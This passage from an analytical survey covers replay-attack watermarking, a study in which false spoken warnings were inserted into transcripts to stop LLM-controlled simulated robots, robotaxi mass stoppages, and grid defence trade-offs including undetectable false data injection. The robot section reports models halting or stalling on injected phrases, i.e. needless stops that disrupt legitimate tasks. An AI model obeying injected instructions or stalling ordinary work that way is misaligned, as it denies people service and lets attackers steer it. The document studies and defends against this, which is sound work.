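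All these detectors depend on at least one signal that the attacker hasn't falsified. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can send exactly the readings the software predicts while driving the plant into whatever state they like.

### Testing the sensors with a secret signal

An attacker who knows nothing about the plant can still produce believable readings by recording normal ones and playing them back. The recorded values were once genuine, so the residual looks normal and the detector raises alarms no more often than usual.

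*Physical watermarking* exposes replayed sensor recordings by adding a small random signal to the machine's commands. The controller checks the measurements for the signal's effect, which an old recording does not contain. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) develops model-based methods of this kind for SCADA systems, the networks operators use to supervise plants remotely.

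The random movement that exposes the attacker also disturbs the process. Suppose ordinary noise varies the readings with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the watermark adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 units. A replay then raises the variance of the residual from 1 to 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. A test that gives one false alarm in 1,000 and detects 98% of replays needs about 1,000 readings to detect this increase. If the watermark is twice as strong, a replay raises the variance from 1 to 2 and the test needs only about 100 readings, but the plant's unproductive movement also roughly doubles.

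*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) gives a method for calculating this loss of performance in advance, so that engineers can choose a watermark accordingly. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) warns that the loss may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems.

Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tested physical watermarking on a scaled-down water distribution network with six consumer tanks. In their scenario, the attacker steals water from a pipe and hides the leak by replaying normal readings. The researchers overrode the valve controllers and set the valve openings at random between 25% and 45%, a range that still met consumers' demand on average. Smaller openings made too little difference to the flow, and larger ones brought it close to its maximum.

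With 250 readings per test, Ahmed and colleagues detected every replay at five of the tanks and 71% at the sixth. With ten readings, detection ranged from 53% to 88%, so an operator has to choose between faster and more reliable detection. Frequent valve movements also use energy and wear out parts, and the method does not suit equipment that can only switch on or off. The researchers did not test an attacker who records the plant while the watermark is running.

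*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for machine tools in which trained software keeps the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthens it when the readings look suspicious. The researchers tested it on an emulated industrial controller, a simulated mass on a spring and a real stepper motor. It detected replays faster and with less loss of performance than the watermarking methods they compared it with. An attacker might try to keep the readings looking suspicious so that the stronger watermark degrades the machine's performance, but a cap on the watermark's strength limits the harm.

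Another method avoids most of the performance loss by changing the sensor's output instead of the machine's movements. The sensor adds a watermark to each reading, and the controller removes it before using the reading, so the process runs as usual. The method fails if the attacker corrupts the reading inside the sensor, before the sensor adds the watermark.

A watermark tests whether a measurement responds to the machine's own actions. If a bystander shouts that a child has just walked up behind a robot, a watermark cannot confirm the warning, because nothing the robot does to its motors would change what the bystander shouts.

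### False warnings spoken to robots

Robots that take spoken instructions in ordinary language face this problem. Software turns speech from the microphone into text, and a language model uses the text to choose an action. A shouted warning and a recording from a hidden loudspeaker can produce the same text. An attacker who compromised an online transcription service could insert that text without playing any sound.

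*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested how four models respond to false warnings: Google's Gemini-3-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B and the open-source InternVL3.5-38B. Each model controlled a simulated household robot. The model received a generated picture of a room, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as moving, picking something up, stopping or alerting a person.

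The researchers inserted 15 short phrases into the transcript. Some were orders to stop, in English or Chinese, and others described hazards such as smoke near the battery. They ran the models with ordinary instructions and with six other sets that added a defence, such as telling the model to distrust all audio or to compare each warning with the camera image.

They counted *hard stops*, in which the robot halted completely, and calculated a *disruption success rate*. This is the share of trials in which the model stopped, alerted a person or merely acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. The table gives both figures as percentages for the five most effective phrases, with hard stops first.

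| Instructions to the model | Gemini | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71 / 77 | 70 / 70 | 45 / 45 | 84 / 96 |
| Obey only registered voices | 39 / 44 | 41 / 75 | 57 / 59 | 94 / 100 |
| Compare with the camera image | 13 / 31 | 10 / 11 | 71 / 71 | 28 / 86 |
| Be cautious but do not stop | 12 / 53 | 8 / 25 | 32 / 34 | 45 / 100 |
| Reason through four checks | 12 / 21 | 14 / 14 | 34 / 34 | 28 / 100 |
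| Distrust all audio | 5 / 5 | 2 / 27 | 30 / 34 | 10 / 98 |
| Require three signals in five seconds | 0 / 39 | 0 / 5 | 30 / 32 | 6 / 87 |

Telling Qwen to distrust all audio cut its hard stops from 84% to 10%, but disruption rose from 96% to 98%. In 88% of trials, the model's output was a statement that it had noted the warning and would not act on it, instead of a useful action. Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption without removing it.

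That conclusion fits Qwen much better than Gemini, whose disruption rate fell from 77% to 5% under the same defence. Even for Qwen, the attack did not cause all of the disruption. Steinberg and Gal report that the 98% rate was 31.5 points higher than the rate without an attack, which implies that Qwen wasted about two-thirds of its decisions even when it was not attacked. Elsewhere they give lower rates for Qwen without an attack, from 5% to about 60%, so it is unclear how much disruption the false warnings added.

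The disruption rate also combines interruptions of very different lengths. An acknowledgement may take a robot one step, while a hard stop may last until somebody restarts it. The instruction to be cautious, used as a defence, also includes alerting the operator, so a model that follows it counts as disrupted. For an operator applying the stopping rule, replacing long halts with brief replies would be an improvement, unless the attacker repeats the warning so often that the robot never gets back to work.

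Instructing the model to obey only registered voices did little because it receives a transcript and cannot identify speakers by voice. The instruction increased hard stops for Qwen and InternVL. Requiring three signals prevented the most hard stops on average, but it would make a robot ignore someone who has time to shout only once.

The models did not learn to ignore the attack in longer conversations. Over four turns with the "distrust all audio" defence, hard stops ranged from 0% to 16.5%, but disruption ranged from 31% to 79%. Even Gemini, which had resisted isolated warnings, was disrupted in almost a third of the turns.

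Steinberg and Gal also tested whether the cause was safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They used a version of Qwen with most of the effects of that training removed. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version. At least in this model, the weakness seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions.

### Different warnings and repeated ones

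Two different warnings stopped the robots more often than the same warning given twice. The results below are for trials using the six most effective phrases.

| Warnings in the transcript | Gemini | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74% | 65% | 38% | 70% |
| The same one twice | 75% | 69% | 36% | 46% |
| Two different ones | 78% | 97% | 66% | 90% |
| The same one three times | 80% | 59% | 29% | 43% |
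| Three different ones | 98% | 96% | 79% | 90% |

In these trials, varied warnings were between 1.0 and 2.7 times as effective as repeated ones, not two to eight times as Steinberg and Gal say. They attribute the advantage to the models treating different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. At least two kinds of signal appeared in the models' written reasoning for 63% of stops after two different warnings, compared with 46% of stops after a repeated one. Combining a stop order with a hazard description also worked slightly better than combining two stop orders (31% against 28%). These differences fit the explanation but do not prove it.

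The reasoning would be sound if the warnings were independent. If each is ten times as likely during a real emergency as at other times, the two together are 100 times as likely. But when one loudspeaker produces both, the second adds almost no evidence. Majority voting among sensors also assumes independence, which a robot that reads only text cannot test.

### Whether the models heeded hazards in the first place

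Steinberg and Gal's most serious claim is that the defences that suppress the attack also suppress the response to real hazards. When told to distrust audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of hazard phrases, and GPT-5-Nano responded to only 0.6%. This is not strong evidence of a trade-off, however, because the models had not responded well before they were given that instruction.

The published results do not show that the models reliably stopped for real hazards before defences were added. Averaged over all models and all seven sets of instructions, a hazard phrase caused a hard stop in only 1.7% to 10.9% of trials. The paper does not give separate figures for hazard phrases without a defence, but the averages limit how high those figures could be. A warning that a small child was approaching caused a stop in 2.0% of trials. If the seven sets had equal numbers of trials, the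 undefended rate would be at most 14%, even if every one of those stops happened without a defence. The same calculation gives a maximum of 22% for a hand in the robot's workspace and 76% for an overheating motor. For some hazards, then, the models rarely stopped even without a defence, so the defences could not have lowered the stop rate by much.

The models rarely made a hard stop, but they responded to some warnings in other ways. In one set of trials, a reported gas leak caused a hard stop 5% of the time but some form of disruption 59% of the time. The disruption rate counts alerting a person as a success for the attacker, although it is a sensible response to a gas leak. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models also checked some claims against the picture. That would explain why they stopped more often for an overheating motor, which no camera could confirm or rule out, than for a spill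 on the floor. If so, the models were telling some false alarms from real hazards. To confirm that, the researchers would have to show that the same models stop when there really is a spill.

The study gives good evidence that changing a model's instructions is an unreliable defence, since the same wording helped one model and failed on another. It gives much weaker evidence that every defence must make a robot less responsive to danger. Steinberg and Gal limit their claim to defences written into the instructions, and say other designs might remove the trade-off.

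### Experiments that could settle the matter

The study used no loudspeaker, microphone or physical robot. A decisive experiment would use all three and mix false warnings with staged hazards, to count needless stops and missed hazards in the same trials. Steinberg and Gal name voice authentication and hardware interlocks among the defences that still need testing. The same trials should also test sensors that could confirm or refute a spoken claim. Each of the three would change a different part of the stopping rule.

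Authenticated audio would identify the speaker before the language model reads the words. This should raise $p$ for the warnings that get through, because a stranger's loudspeaker could no longer produce them. But a visitor who sees a child in danger would have no registered voice, and an attacker might play a recording of a registered voice. Authentication also fails if the attacker controls the software that performs it. The trials would need to include both true and false warnings from strangers.

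A machine can check a warning against an independent sensor. A robot with a temperature sensor in its motor could dismiss a false report of overheating, whoever made it, and an attacker would then have to corrupt the sensor as well as the audio. This does not work for hazards the robot has no sensor for, such as a crack in a beam overhead.

A hardware interlock, a circuit that cuts power to the motors whatever the language model decides, makes a missed warning less harmful. For instance, it might do this when a person's hand breaks a light beam around the robot. If an interlock prevented 99% of the injuries that follow from an ignored warning, missing a warning would be 10 times as bad as stopping needlessly, down from 1,000 times. The robot should then stop when the chance that a warning is real is at least 1 in 11, up from 1 in 1,001, so it could ignore unverified speech once more than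 ten in every eleven warnings were fake. Somebody could still stop it by breaking the beam, but only from beside the robot.

To show with 95% confidence that a defence misses fewer than one real hazard in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 staged hazards with no misses. At one minute each, that is 50 hours of robot time for each kind of hazard, which a laboratory could manage. The attacker in the trials should also know the defence and adapt to it, because the CUSUM detector that Urbina and colleagues tested on the pH stage caught every attack until they assumed the attacker knew its threshold.

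## Is a stopped vehicle a safe vehicle?

How readily a machine should stop in response to an alarm depends partly on how much harm a needless stop does. Supporters of stopping when in doubt assume that a needless stop does little harm, even for a car in traffic. The best test of that assumption so far is three occasions since December 2025 when many robotaxis stopped at once. Nobody has shown that an attacker caused any of them, so they are evidence of what an attack could trigger but not of how easy such an attack would be.

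### What a minimal risk condition requires

An automated vehicle that cannot continue normally enters a *minimal risk condition*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, used to define this as a "low-risk operating condition" and did not require the car to stop. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of new rules, changed it to a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The new definition does not specify where the car should stop, and it mentions only crashes, so a car that blocks a fire engine could still meet it.

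Where a vehicle stops matters because other drivers need enough distance to stop before they reach it. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 41 m to stop from 15 m/s on a city street, and 120 m from 30 m/s on a motorway. If a bend hides a stopped car until the driver is 80 m away, the city driver stops well short of it, but the motorway driver hits it at almost 22 m/s (79 km/h).

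The safest place to stop is usually out of the traffic, but a car needs working sensors and software to get there. It has to find a gap in the next lane, steer through it and recognise a free space at the kerb. A car that can no longer detect its surroundings may only be able to brake where it is. An attack on perception can therefore force a car to stop and also prevent it from reaching a safer place to do so.

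Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2023 crash in which a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off again to pull over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Staying still would have been safer in that case, but it might not be on a motorway.

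### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. The assistant advises the car but does not drive it. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages.

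The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

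Over those eleven hours the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car, for a total of at least 53 hours. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a city hearing, reports that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself and that people had to collect the car in at least 63 cases. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to confuse stops with cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have crossed more than four dark signals for every long stop. Hundreds of cars facing the same problem at once can block many streets even if each car handles it well most of the time.

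SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Three of the city's fire department responses ran into trouble:

| Time of dispatch | Emergency | Effect of the Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 2:18 p.m. | Fire at the substation | Firefighters had to move it so that more units could arrive |
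| 5:14 p.m. | Ambulance call | The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | Building fire | It blocked a fire crew; 21 minutes after the first warning to avoid the area, a dispatcher was still on hold |

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, much of it on hold. One bus or tram waited 41 minutes behind a stopped car. The city says many incidents are missing from its records because staff were busy with the emergency. It also says it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. The filing has no information on whether the ambulance's delay harmed a patient.

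The obstruction at the substation happened more than two hours before the surge in requests, so faster answers might not have prevented it. Experts disagreed about what caused the later stops. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), some suspected that a loss of mobile phone service had cut the cars off from remote staff. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cars' software had not failed. He blamed Waymo for having too few resources to help so many cars at once, and thought it should have suspended the service sooner. Waymo attributed the stops to a backlog of requests, which fits Koopman's explanation better than a loss of phone service.

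### Why the queue grew

A small overload can cause long delays, because a queue's waiting time does not rise in proportion to the number of requests. Suppose one assistant takes 30 seconds on average to deal with a request, and can therefore answer $\mu$ = 2 a minute. If $\lambda$ requests arrive each minute at random, and the handling times also vary randomly, the average time from request to answer is

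$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} \qquad (\lambda < \mu)$$

| Requests per minute | Average time until the answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute |
| 1.5 | 2 minutes |
| 1.9 | 10 minutes |
| 1.98 | 50 minutes |
| 2 or more | Grows without limit |

When requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, waits keep getting longer. If 60 requests a minute reach a team that can answer 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait 15 minutes. After an hour, it will wait half an hour.

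In a real fleet, the delay is limited because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars each ask for help about ten minutes after their last answer. They would send 80 requests a minute if none had to wait, but the team can answer only 40. The queue grows until 400 cars are stopped, because the other 400 then send only 40 requests a minute. Each stopped car waits about ten minutes for an answer, and half the fleet is always blocking a road somewhere. A company should therefore take cars off the road early, because the queue would almost disappear with only 400 cars.

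An operator needs few assistants when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason. An attacker who confused many cars at once would have the same effect, and would have to keep requests above the staff's capacity only until a backlog formed.

Waymo has since changed the software. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At the city hearing in March 2026, Waymo described more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first, but would not say how many remote assistants it has per car.

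These changes let the cars cross more dark signals without a human check. How much safety is lost depends on how often the assistants were correcting a mistake. If the assistants almost always told the car to go, the checks delayed traffic and prevented few crashes. If one answer in a hundred stopped a car from pulling out in front of someone, checks at 7,000 crossings would have done so 70 times.

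### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in live traffic in Wuhan, China. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's return, quotes the police notice. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article from the news portal Phoenix, adds details not in the quoted notice.

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
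| Several cars stopped in the road and could not move | Police |
| A system fault was the likely cause | Police, as a preliminary finding |
| Passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt | Police |
| 80 to 100 cars stopped, some on major ring roads | Press |
| The cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers | Press |
| Several vehicles crashed into stopped cars from behind | Press |
| One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road | Press |

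The reports of crashes do not contradict the police, since a rear-end collision can damage cars without injuring anyone. A passenger said customer service had told them that the network had failed. This gives some support to the explanation that the cars lost their connection, but a call-centre employee may not have known the cause. Baidu had still not published the cause by early September.

If the press account is right, the cars followed their rule correctly when they lost the link. They entered a minimal risk condition, which for many meant stopping on a main road. Unlike in San Francisco, no queue had to build up first. A single lost connection stopped cars across the city, so an attacker who cut the same link could expect the same result. Baidu's updated terms of service list hacking among the known risks, alongside power and network failures, but that is not evidence that hackers were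 involved in March.

The stoppage also led to a much longer loss of service. Baidu suspended Apollo Go throughout Wuhan the next day, and the cars returned only in August, to some suburban districts. A supporter of caution could call that a reasonable pause while engineers looked for the fault, but an attacker who wanted to remove the service would have succeeded for four months.

A draft mandatory standard in China deals with the weakness described in the press. When communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, a car's own system would have to choose a reasonable response instead of leaving the problem to remote staff. The drafters completed the version for final approval on 16 June 2026, according to 凤凰网, which still described it as a draft in July. The rule will help only if inspectors take "reasonable" to mean that the car keeps driving until it reaches a safer place, because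 a car that brakes in the middle of an elevated road has also responded on its own.

### The Fourth of July and the federal regulator

Flat batteries were only part of the problem in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) quotes Lurie's letter to the state, which said that Waymo cars had struggled with the crowds and traffic even before the fireworks began. By the end of the show, cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and shuttle buses could not get through. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the event. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of cars stalled and crews had to tow several.

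A car with a flat battery cannot drive to a safe place to stop, so the battery is part of its safety system. An operator could require each car to keep enough charge to leave a traffic jam and reach a parking space. This would reduce the number of trips per charge, but it would also protect against deliberately caused jams. Waymo answered the mayor's criticism by citing other large events, including World Cup matches, that its cars had served without such trouble.

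Four days later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, wrote to every developer of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) describes a "clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances over several months, and calls a car that cannot deal safely with emergency workers "a danger to the general public". It rejects the excuse that emergency scenes are rare events that developers could not have expected. The agency summoned the companies to meetings by the end of July and warned that it would use its enforcement powers, but set no repair deadline and named no penalty.

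The letter describes some cars that blocked ambulances and others that drove straight into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Making every car stop less readily would help with the blocked ambulances but make the other failures worse. The letter gives no figures for either kind of failure, so readers can't tell from it which is more common.

### Rules for stopped cars

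California first defined the stop and now also regulates what happens afterwards. Since 1 July, rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 have required companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. The rules also let emergency officials order a company to direct its cars out of an area, and let the DMV limit a fleet's size, hours or territory. Previously the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars blocked emergency vehicles in August 2023, it had to persuade the company to halve its fleet.

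A limit on fleet size directly reduces the queue, because fewer cars send fewer requests. The 30-second rule is harder to meet in a crisis, when dispatchers and cars need help at the same time. A company could answer every call promptly and still have nobody free to move the car. SFMTA therefore asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises with city agencies to test them.

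Companies must also report each *vehicle immobilisation*, including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on railway tracks or was one of several that stopped together. These are the right details, but the definition covers only cars in a traffic lane that somebody has to collect or drive away, in person or remotely. In the blackout, more than 1,500 of the 1,593 long stops ended with the car driving on, so none of those would count.

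### The crashes that caution prevents

The case for cautious driving rests on crash rates. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. According to the California Assembly paper, all companies nationwide have reported a combined 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths since 2021. These totals are small, but we can't calculate a crash rate from them without the number of miles driven.

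Neither San Francisco's filing nor the Wuhan police notice records anyone hurt by a stopped car. Judging by the injuries officials have counted so far, a fleet that drives carefully and sometimes blocks the road looks much safer than the human drivers it replaces.

However, that comparison reflects every difference between the cars and human drivers, including the rule that the cars stop when in doubt. Even without that rule, the cars would avoid many crashes caused by drunk, tired or distracted drivers, so the benefit of the rule alone could be large or small. Crash rates also leave out harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late, and they may miss a collision between two other vehicles further back in the queue behind a stopped car.

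Caution may also affect which kinds of crash occur. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. NHTSA investigated Cruise over hard braking that had led to such collisions, and closed the case in August 2024 after the company corrected its software. The 58% figure does not show who was at fault or how many of the cars had braked needlessly. The share could also be high because the cars avoid most other kinds of crash.

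A rough calculation shows how much the missing numbers matter. Suppose that stopping when in doubt prevents 20 serious injuries a year in one city, and that a night like the blackout obstructs three emergency responses. Seven such nights a year would cancel the benefit if every obstruction led to a serious injury, but it would take more than 330 if only one in 50 did. Accidental stoppages on this scale happen fewer than seven times a year, but an attacker might be able to cause them more often.

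### The data that would settle it

The useful comparison sets the injuries and emergency delays that stops cause against the crashes they prevent, both per million miles driven. For every stop of more than a minute or two, a company would record the place, the duration, the reason and whether the car was in a traffic lane. Cities would add any emergency vehicles the stop delayed, the length of each delay and its effect on the patient or the fire. The count would have to include crashes among the vehicles behind, even if none of them hit the robotaxi.

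Crashes avoided by stopping are harder to count, but engineers could estimate them by replaying the recorded scene of each stop in a simulator and letting the car continue, to see how often it would have hit something. Waymo could also compare near misses at dark signals in blackouts after its software change with those from before it, when its cars requested confirmation more often. Both tests should separate accidental stops from those people cause deliberately, including as pranks.

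California already requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more to the Public Utilities Commission, but Waymo treats the details as confidential and released its blackout totals as an exception. San Francisco's agencies have asked the commission to reject such confidentiality claims, because they cannot plan for the next emergency without knowing where the cars stopped and for how long.

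## When a protective shutdown of infrastructure does the harm

A stopped robotaxi blocks a street, but shutting down a pipeline or part of a power grid can leave millions of people without fuel or electricity. *Response-induced risk* is the risk of physical harm from the defensive response rather than the attack itself.

When an office security team suspects that a laptop has been compromised, it usually disconnects it from the network and investigates afterwards, so one employee loses a few hours of work. In a power grid or a chemical plant, other equipment may depend on the suspect device, and disconnecting it can leave operators unable to see or control part of the process.

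### What a grid loses when a device is disconnected

A grid's control centre uses a limited number of meters to work out where power is flowing. Suppose one line brings 100 MW into a junction and two others carry away 60 MW and 40 MW. Power in must equal power out (ignoring small losses), so any two readings give the third. If operators disconnect one suspect meter, they can still calculate the missing reading, but they can no longer use it to check the other two. If they then lose a second meter, they cannot tell how the power divides.

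Disconnection can also unbalance a grid, because generation has to match demand from moment to moment. Suppose three generators together supply 300 MW and demand falls by 30 MW. If operators have stopped two of them from accepting remote commands, and those two hold their output, the third has to make the whole reduction. If it can reduce its output by only 20 MW, generation exceeds demand by 10 MW and the grid's frequency rises. In a chemical plant, disconnecting the controller for a reactor's cooling system could let the reactor overheat.

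Leaving a suspect device connected is also dangerous, because an attacker can use it for false data injection. For example, if one meter measures incoming power and two measure outgoing power, an attacker who controls only the incoming meter and changes its reading from 100 MW to 110 MW can be detected because the readings no longer add up. An attacker who controls all three meters can pass this check by reporting 110 MW coming in and 66 MW and 44 MW going out.

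The same trick works on a whole grid. Let $x$ be the grid's true state and $H$ the matrix that converts a state into the readings it should produce. With measurement noise $\eta$, the meters send $z = Hx + \eta$. An attacker who wants to shift the estimated state by $c$ adds $Hc$ to the readings:

$$z + Hc = H(x + c) + \eta$$

These are exactly the readings that a grid in state $x + c$ would produce with the same noise. The residual does not change, so a detector that relies on it cannot detect the attack.

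### Four costs of a response

*Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, September 2026) proposes a way to choose between these dangers. *Zero trust* is a security approach in which a system checks every request for access, even from devices inside its own network. Office systems usually refuse doubtful requests. Lotto and colleagues argue that refusing access in a physical system needs its own risk assessment, and they distinguish four quantities.

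| Quantity | Meaning | Example: a generator stops accepting remote commands |
|---|---|---|
| Residual cyber risk | Harm an attacker could still do with the remaining access | The generator's forged readings still reach the control centre |
| Operating loss | Worse service or control, without physical harm | Other generators have to make every adjustment |
| Response-induced risk | Physical harm from the restriction | Surplus power raises the frequency |
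| Switching cost | Effort of changing modes and changing back | Staff have to test the generator before reconnecting it |

The software chooses the response $\sigma$ with the lowest weighted total:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma \in \mathcal{F}} \big[\lambda_1 R_{\text{cyber}} + \lambda_2 C_{\text{operating}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{response}} + \lambda_4 C_{\text{switching}}\big]$$

The set $\mathcal{F}$ includes only responses that meet every fixed safety condition. It therefore excludes any response that would badly overload a power line, however well that response contains the attacker.

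To calculate response-induced risk, the software predicts the physical harm $C(\sigma)$ under the response and the harm $C_{\text{ref}}$ under a reference, such as leaving everything connected. It assumes that the attacker does nothing further in either case:

$$R_{\text{response}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; C(\sigma) - C_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

For example, if restricting a generator has a 20% chance of leaving 10 MWh of demand unmet, and keeping it connected has no such risk, the response-induced risk is 2 MWh. The software counts the benefit of preventing an attack only once, as a reduction in residual cyber risk.

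People still have to choose the weights $\lambda$. The formula does not determine how large a blackout a grid operator should risk to remove an intruder, and Lotto and colleagues leave the choice of weights to future work.

### Seeing, influencing and commanding

An operator who can only connect or disconnect a device often has to give up more of its functions than the threat requires. Lotto and colleagues therefore separate the permissions for staff to see a device's measurements, for those measurements to influence automatic control, and for the device to accept remote commands.

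| Mode | Staff see its measurements | Measurements influence control | Remote commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guarded | All or some | Less, or after extra checks | Within limits |
| Observation-only | Some | Little or none | No |
| Safe-local | Only those needed for fallback | Only local safety and recovery functions | Few or none |
| Isolated | No | No | No, apart from protected recovery |

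Blocking commands alone would not contain an attacker, because forged measurements can still lead the control software to send bad commands to healthy equipment. In observation-only mode, operators can still see a suspect reading, but the control software does not use it. This relies on staff remembering that the reading is suspect. If they adjust a generator by hand in response to it, the attacker regains some influence.

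The safe-local mode requires equipment that can run without the control centre, as some already can. Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure* describes an attack on more than 30 renewable energy sites during severe winter weather in December 2025. The attackers disabled communications and remote control at many of them, but electricity generation and heat supply in Poland continued.

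### The test on a simulated grid

Lotto and colleagues tested their software on the IEEE 30-bus system, a standard model of a small power grid with 30 junctions, 41 lines and six controllable generators. The control centre estimated 29 unknown quantities from 55 measurements, so some of the measurements were redundant.

Each simulated attack began at a few measuring devices and spread to others. The attacker forged patterns that are undetectable when complete, but could change only the readings from compromised devices, so some patterns were incomplete and easier to detect. The first experiment compared the graduated modes with no defence and with a simple defence that either trusted or isolated each device.

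| Average result | No defence | Trust or isolate | Graduated modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices compromised | 9.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Attacks that escaped detection and shifted the estimate | 69.9% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Measurements visible to staff | 100% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Uncertainty of the estimate (no defence = 1) | 1.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Both defences contained most of the attack. Lotto and colleagues present the choice between them as a trade-off between containment and information, but the graduated modes kept an average of only about 0.25 more of the 55 measurements visible than simple isolation did, and they did slightly worse on everything else.

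The uncertainty score includes a penalty of 100 for each step in which too few trusted measurements remained to estimate the grid's state. Restrictions cannot make the estimate more precise in the other steps, so the averages imply that each defence left the control centre unable to estimate the state in at most about 3% of steps.

The second experiment restricted the generators as well. Lotto and colleagues ran 8,000 decisions at each of three demand levels, and compared each result with what happened when every generator accepted the same instructions. The restrictions broke at least one fixed safety condition in 15 decisions at normal demand, 18 when demand was 5% higher and 23 when it was 10% higher. There were no such failures without the restrictions. All 23 failures at the highest demand were surpluses of power, and in each, at least one generator kept its old output because it no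 longer accepted remote commands.

Failures in 0.2% to 0.3% of decisions are rare, but they show that a protective restriction can do physical harm in the model. The restrictions may still have been justified, because the comparison leaves out what an attacker might have done with control of those generators.

The software predicted zero response-induced risk for every option it chose, and removing that prediction changed none of the 24,000 decisions. One likely reason it missed the harm is that it used forecast demand, whereas the failures occurred at actual demand.

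Lotto and colleagues then added a prediction of the grid's frequency over the next five seconds. This changed 92 of 8,000 decisions. The frequency was steadier in 40 of those cases, less steady in 49 and the same in three, so the extra prediction brought no clear benefit.

Slow security checks had a clearer effect. When the delay before a generator could act on a command rose from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds (from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds in guarded mode), the average peak frequency error grew from 0.028 to 0.042 Hz, and the frequency took 0.23 seconds to settle instead of 0.08. Both errors are far below the 1.5 Hz at which the study counted a failure, but they mean that the delay from a security check makes the frequency less stable even when the check approves every command.

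Lotto and colleagues tested their method on one simplified grid against one family of attacks, using a model that left out voltage changes, cascading failures and attackers who adapt. They conclude that software can represent and record these trade-offs, but they have not shown that it can resolve them, and they do not claim that their method makes grids safer.

### How a safety check can let an attacker in

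A response can also do harm by giving the attacker new access. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, published a method in October 2026 for finding such cases before an attacker does. It joins three kinds of diagram that security and safety teams usually draw separately:

- An *attack graph* shows which steps an attacker could take, what each step requires and what it changes.
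- A *fault tree* shows how small faults combine into serious ones.
- An *event tree* lists the safety steps that follow a fault, in order, with a yes-or-no outcome for each.

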